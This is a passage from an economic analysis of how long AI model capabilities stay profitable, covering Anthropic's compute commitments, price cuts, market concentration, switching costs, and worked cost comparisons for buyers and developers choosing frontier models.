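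Even exact company accounts would not show whether each model earns back its cost. Suppose every model earns 1.5 times its cost, half a year after the developer pays for it, and costs rise 3.5-fold a year. For each dollar spent six months ago, the developer now takes in $1.50 and spends $1.87 on the next model, so it reports a loss although every model is profitable. A developer that stopped building new models could also report a large profit for a few months, even if its existing models never earned back their cost.

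### Fixed bills and free customers

How long a capability stays profitable matters more when costs are fixed in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with payments running to 2045 and $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at the summer quarter's level for four quarters, it would total $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to cover these payments from revenue alone. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit.

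Customers have made no matching commitment to Anthropic. According to Sacra, they had contracted for $13.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet recorded as revenue, which is less than one quarter's sales. The main point of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) is that customers can leave at any time.

So far, though, price cuts have reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly. The company estimated that lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost it about $600 million between the spring and summer quarters. That is 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by 47% in a typical quarter. A price cut of that size across all of Anthropic's sales would have cost it about $8.3 billion.

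The gap between 3.4% and 47% is the best evidence that a company's income doesn't have to fall with market prices, but it is poor evidence that any one capability keeps its price, because Anthropic replaced its models several times during 2026. A customer who pays the same rate for a better model has received a price cut that doesn't appear in the $600 million.

### Earning money without a lead

A company can profit from a capability that others already offer if it spends little on development. In the illustration, a developer with no lead would still recover any development cost below 4.8 months of its initial gross profit.

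Stewart reports annualised revenue of $4.0 billion for ByteDance's AI business, $2.4 billion for Alibaba's, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1.0 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. If DeepSeek kept a hypothetical 30% of its revenue after serving costs, it would earn $25 million a month and could recover about $120 million per model without ever having the leading model.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and GPT-4.5 at $340 million. The DeepSeek figure is far below $120 million, but a training run is only part of the development cost. These revenues don't show whether any of the six companies makes a profit. ByteDance and Alibaba have other large businesses, so they can afford to sell AI at a loss for a long time.

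### Does maturity set the date?

The idea that a capability's maturity indicates how much longer it will be profitable depends on four steps, each of which can fail. As the capability matures, more suppliers offer it, competition lowers its price, the lower price removes the profit, and the developer then earns more at the frontier.

New suppliers have entered the market. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. Du finds that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a market going from 2.2 equal-sized companies to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but US regulators' 2023 guidelines classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

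Revenue shares give a different result. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and the six Chinese companies, they produce an HHI of about 4,350 for October 2026, close to Du's value for 2023. This excludes Google, but even if Google earned $20 billion a year from AI models, the HHI would still be about 3,400. DeepSeek has less than 1% of the eight companies' combined revenue. Cheap suppliers seem to gain usage much faster than revenue.

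A new supplier does not always lower the price. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to compete with Claude Fable 5.1, it charged the same price as Anthropic, so two close rivals at the frontier can leave the price unchanged, at least for a while. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, cost $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, but DeepSeek may have had a cheaper design or sold at a loss.

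Du also reports that flagship prices show almost no steady decline, while the prices of the cheapest group of models halve every 1.1 years. The flagship result is partly due to Du's definition of a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the group, so the flagship trend doesn't include that price cut.

The effect of lower prices on profit depends on serving costs and volume. Three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the model's smallest version, by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to cheaper serving, achieved partly by using GPT-5.6 itself. Both explanations can be true, but they have opposite implications for profit. If serving costs also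 fell by 80%, Luna's percentage margin didn't change.

OpenAI at first kept the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, unchanged, but three weeks later it cut that price too. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), input became 20% cheaper and output a third cheaper, until at least November 21. A customer who sends three input tokens for every output token pays 29% less. If serving that customer cost OpenAI half the old price and that cost didn't fall, its profit per token fell by 58%, and usage would have to grow to 2.4 times its previous level to bring in the same total profit.

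The maturity of a capability is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay profitable. A much cheaper follower to GPT-6 Astra seems to have appeared within weeks, long before anyone could have called Astra's capability mature. Individual signs of maturity are more useful, because they suggest different things about price, volume and margin.

| Sign | Price | Volume | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
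| Several suppliers | Falls if a newcomer is much cheaper | Grows, but more sellers share it | Falls unless serving gets cheaper too |
| Falling concentration | Likely to fall, with uncertain timing | Little indication | Falls if customers can switch easily |
| Stable quality | Little effect alone | Grows as buyers come to rely on it | Can hold, but rivals are easier to compare |
| Open-weight equivalent | Falls towards the cost of running the model | Grows, partly on other companies' servers | Falls towards that of a hosting business |
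| Routine use | Falls slowly for existing customers | Large and steady | Holds while switching is a nuisance |

An open-weight equivalent is probably the strongest warning that a capability's profitable life is ending, because it lets any company with chips compete without paying for development. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose Composer 2.5 model is built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Routine use is a sign that a capability has matured, but it can lengthen the capability's profitable life.

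Falling concentration may be an early sign of a break in prices. Concentration had already fallen to 3,215 by early 2024, just before the sharpest break in Du's price data that May. But Du had only 16 prices from before the break, and one episode can't establish a pattern.

### Why profit can outlast a lead

If profit per task halves every 3.3 months, volume has to grow about 12-fold a year to keep total profit level. AI use has sometimes grown almost that fast. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much. Much of that money went on newer models, so the figure doesn't show that demand for any old capability grew ninefold. Usage costs can also limit growth, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says some organisations have already cut back because of them.

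Switching costs give a seller only limited protection, even with large customers. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a few such decisions could reduce it substantially.

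Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of Astra. It also mentions claims that summer is a weak season. A company growing that fast was also bound to slow at some point. Still, revenue grew by $5.4 billion in what Mowshowitz considers a bad quarter for the models, which suggests that customers don't leave as soon as something better appears.

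Even small switching costs can delay a company's switch to a cheaper model when models change often. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on a model and a rival's model would cost 30% less. Testing and adapting its software would cost $60,000, which the savings would cover in four months. If the company expects an even cheaper model within three months, waiting is reasonable, and the current seller keeps the business a little longer.

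Bundling works in a similar way. Forrester expects Claude to appear in software that companies already use, whether or not they choose it. Subscriptions, which bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue, also separate the price from the amount of work done. If a $20 monthly plan costs $10 to serve and that cost halves, the seller's monthly profit rises from $10 to $15, unless competition forces it to raise the usage limits, as often happens.

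A chip shortage can keep prices from falling, because a rival with a good model can't take many customers without the capacity to serve them. The shortage helps only sellers that secured their chips early. It hurt Anthropic because $5 billion of its computing was short-term.

A chip shortage can also lead a developer to retire a capability while it is still profitable. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $3 of gross profit with an old model and $8 with a new one, and there is enough demand for either model to keep the chip busy. The developer then gives up $5 of gross profit for every hour the chip runs the old model. With plenty of chips, it could run both.

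### When a buyer should move to a frontier model

A buyer should compare the full cost of getting a task done. If a person redoes whatever the model gets wrong, the cost per successfully completed task is

*a* + *k* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

where *a* is the model's fee, *k* is the cost of checking, *s* is the success rate and *F* is the cost of a failure. If checking costs the same for both models, the dearer one is worth buying when

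*F* × (gain in success rate) > extra fee

Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.1 at five times those prices. Suppose a task uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, and redoing a failed task takes $120 of someone's time. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
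| Model's fee | $3 | $15 |
| Checking | $10 | $10 |
| Success rate | 70% | 85% |
| Average cost of redoing failures | $36 | $18 |
| Cost per completed task | $49 | $43 |

Fable is the better buy here, even though it costs five times as much. Sonnet becomes the better buy when a failure costs less than $80, which is the extra $12 for Fable divided by its 15-point gain in success rate. If redoing a failed task cost $60, the average cost per task, including failures, would be $31 with Sonnet and $34 with Fable.

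Undetected mistakes can matter more than either figure. If checking misses one failure in ten and each missed failure causes $2,000 of damage, Fable's advantage grows from $6 to about $34 per task.

Switching models also costs money. If adapting to Fable costs $3,000 and saves $6 a task, the buyer needs to run 500 tasks before the next switch to break even.

Using both models may be cheaper than sending every task to one. Suppose Fable can do everything Sonnet can, plus half of what Sonnet gets wrong. If the buyer tries Sonnet first and gives Fable only the 30% of tasks that Sonnet fails, the cost falls to $38.50 per task and the success rate stays at 85%. A developer will forecast a frontier model's sales more accurately from its share of difficult tasks than from every task it can do.

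Published scores suggest that the cheaper model often costs less per solved problem when failed attempts cost nothing beyond their tokens. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. After the August price cut, Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token. If both models use the same number of tokens and a buyer can retry until one succeeds, Astra costs about 1.8 times as much per solved problem. Astra's higher price makes sense for problems that Sol can't solve in any number of attempts, or when there is only time for one attempt.

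Better software around the same model can be worth as much as a better model. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI 3 for $26,000 with the standard setup. With OpenAI's own setup, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. Buyers should probably try improving the software before paying for the next frontier model.

### When a developer should move

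Once a developer has paid to develop a capability, that cost shouldn't affect whether it keeps selling the capability. It should keep selling as long as the price covers the cost of serving or, if chips are scarce, what the same chips could earn elsewhere. Whether to build the next improvement is a separate decision, and falling profits on the old product aren't enough to justify it. The improvement has to earn more than its own development cost plus any profit it takes from the old product.

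Suppose the old capability earns $150 million a month and its monthly profit halves every 3.3 months, leaving about $0.7 billion still to earn. The new capability comes from the $2 billion project in the earlier illustration, which makes a net profit of $0.6 billion. If launching it ended the old capability's sales and no rival was close, the developer would be about $0.1 billion worse off, so it should wait or find a way to sell both.

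If a rival will release something similar in two months and wipe out those sales anyway, the developer gives up only two months of the old profit by launching, or about $0.2 billion. The developer then gains about $0.4 billion overall, provided the new step still gets its four months without a close rival. If the rival cuts that lead to two months, the new step earns just enough to cover its own cost, and the developer would do better to skip it. The threat of competition can therefore be a reason to launch early or not at all, depending on how long a lead the developer can still expect.
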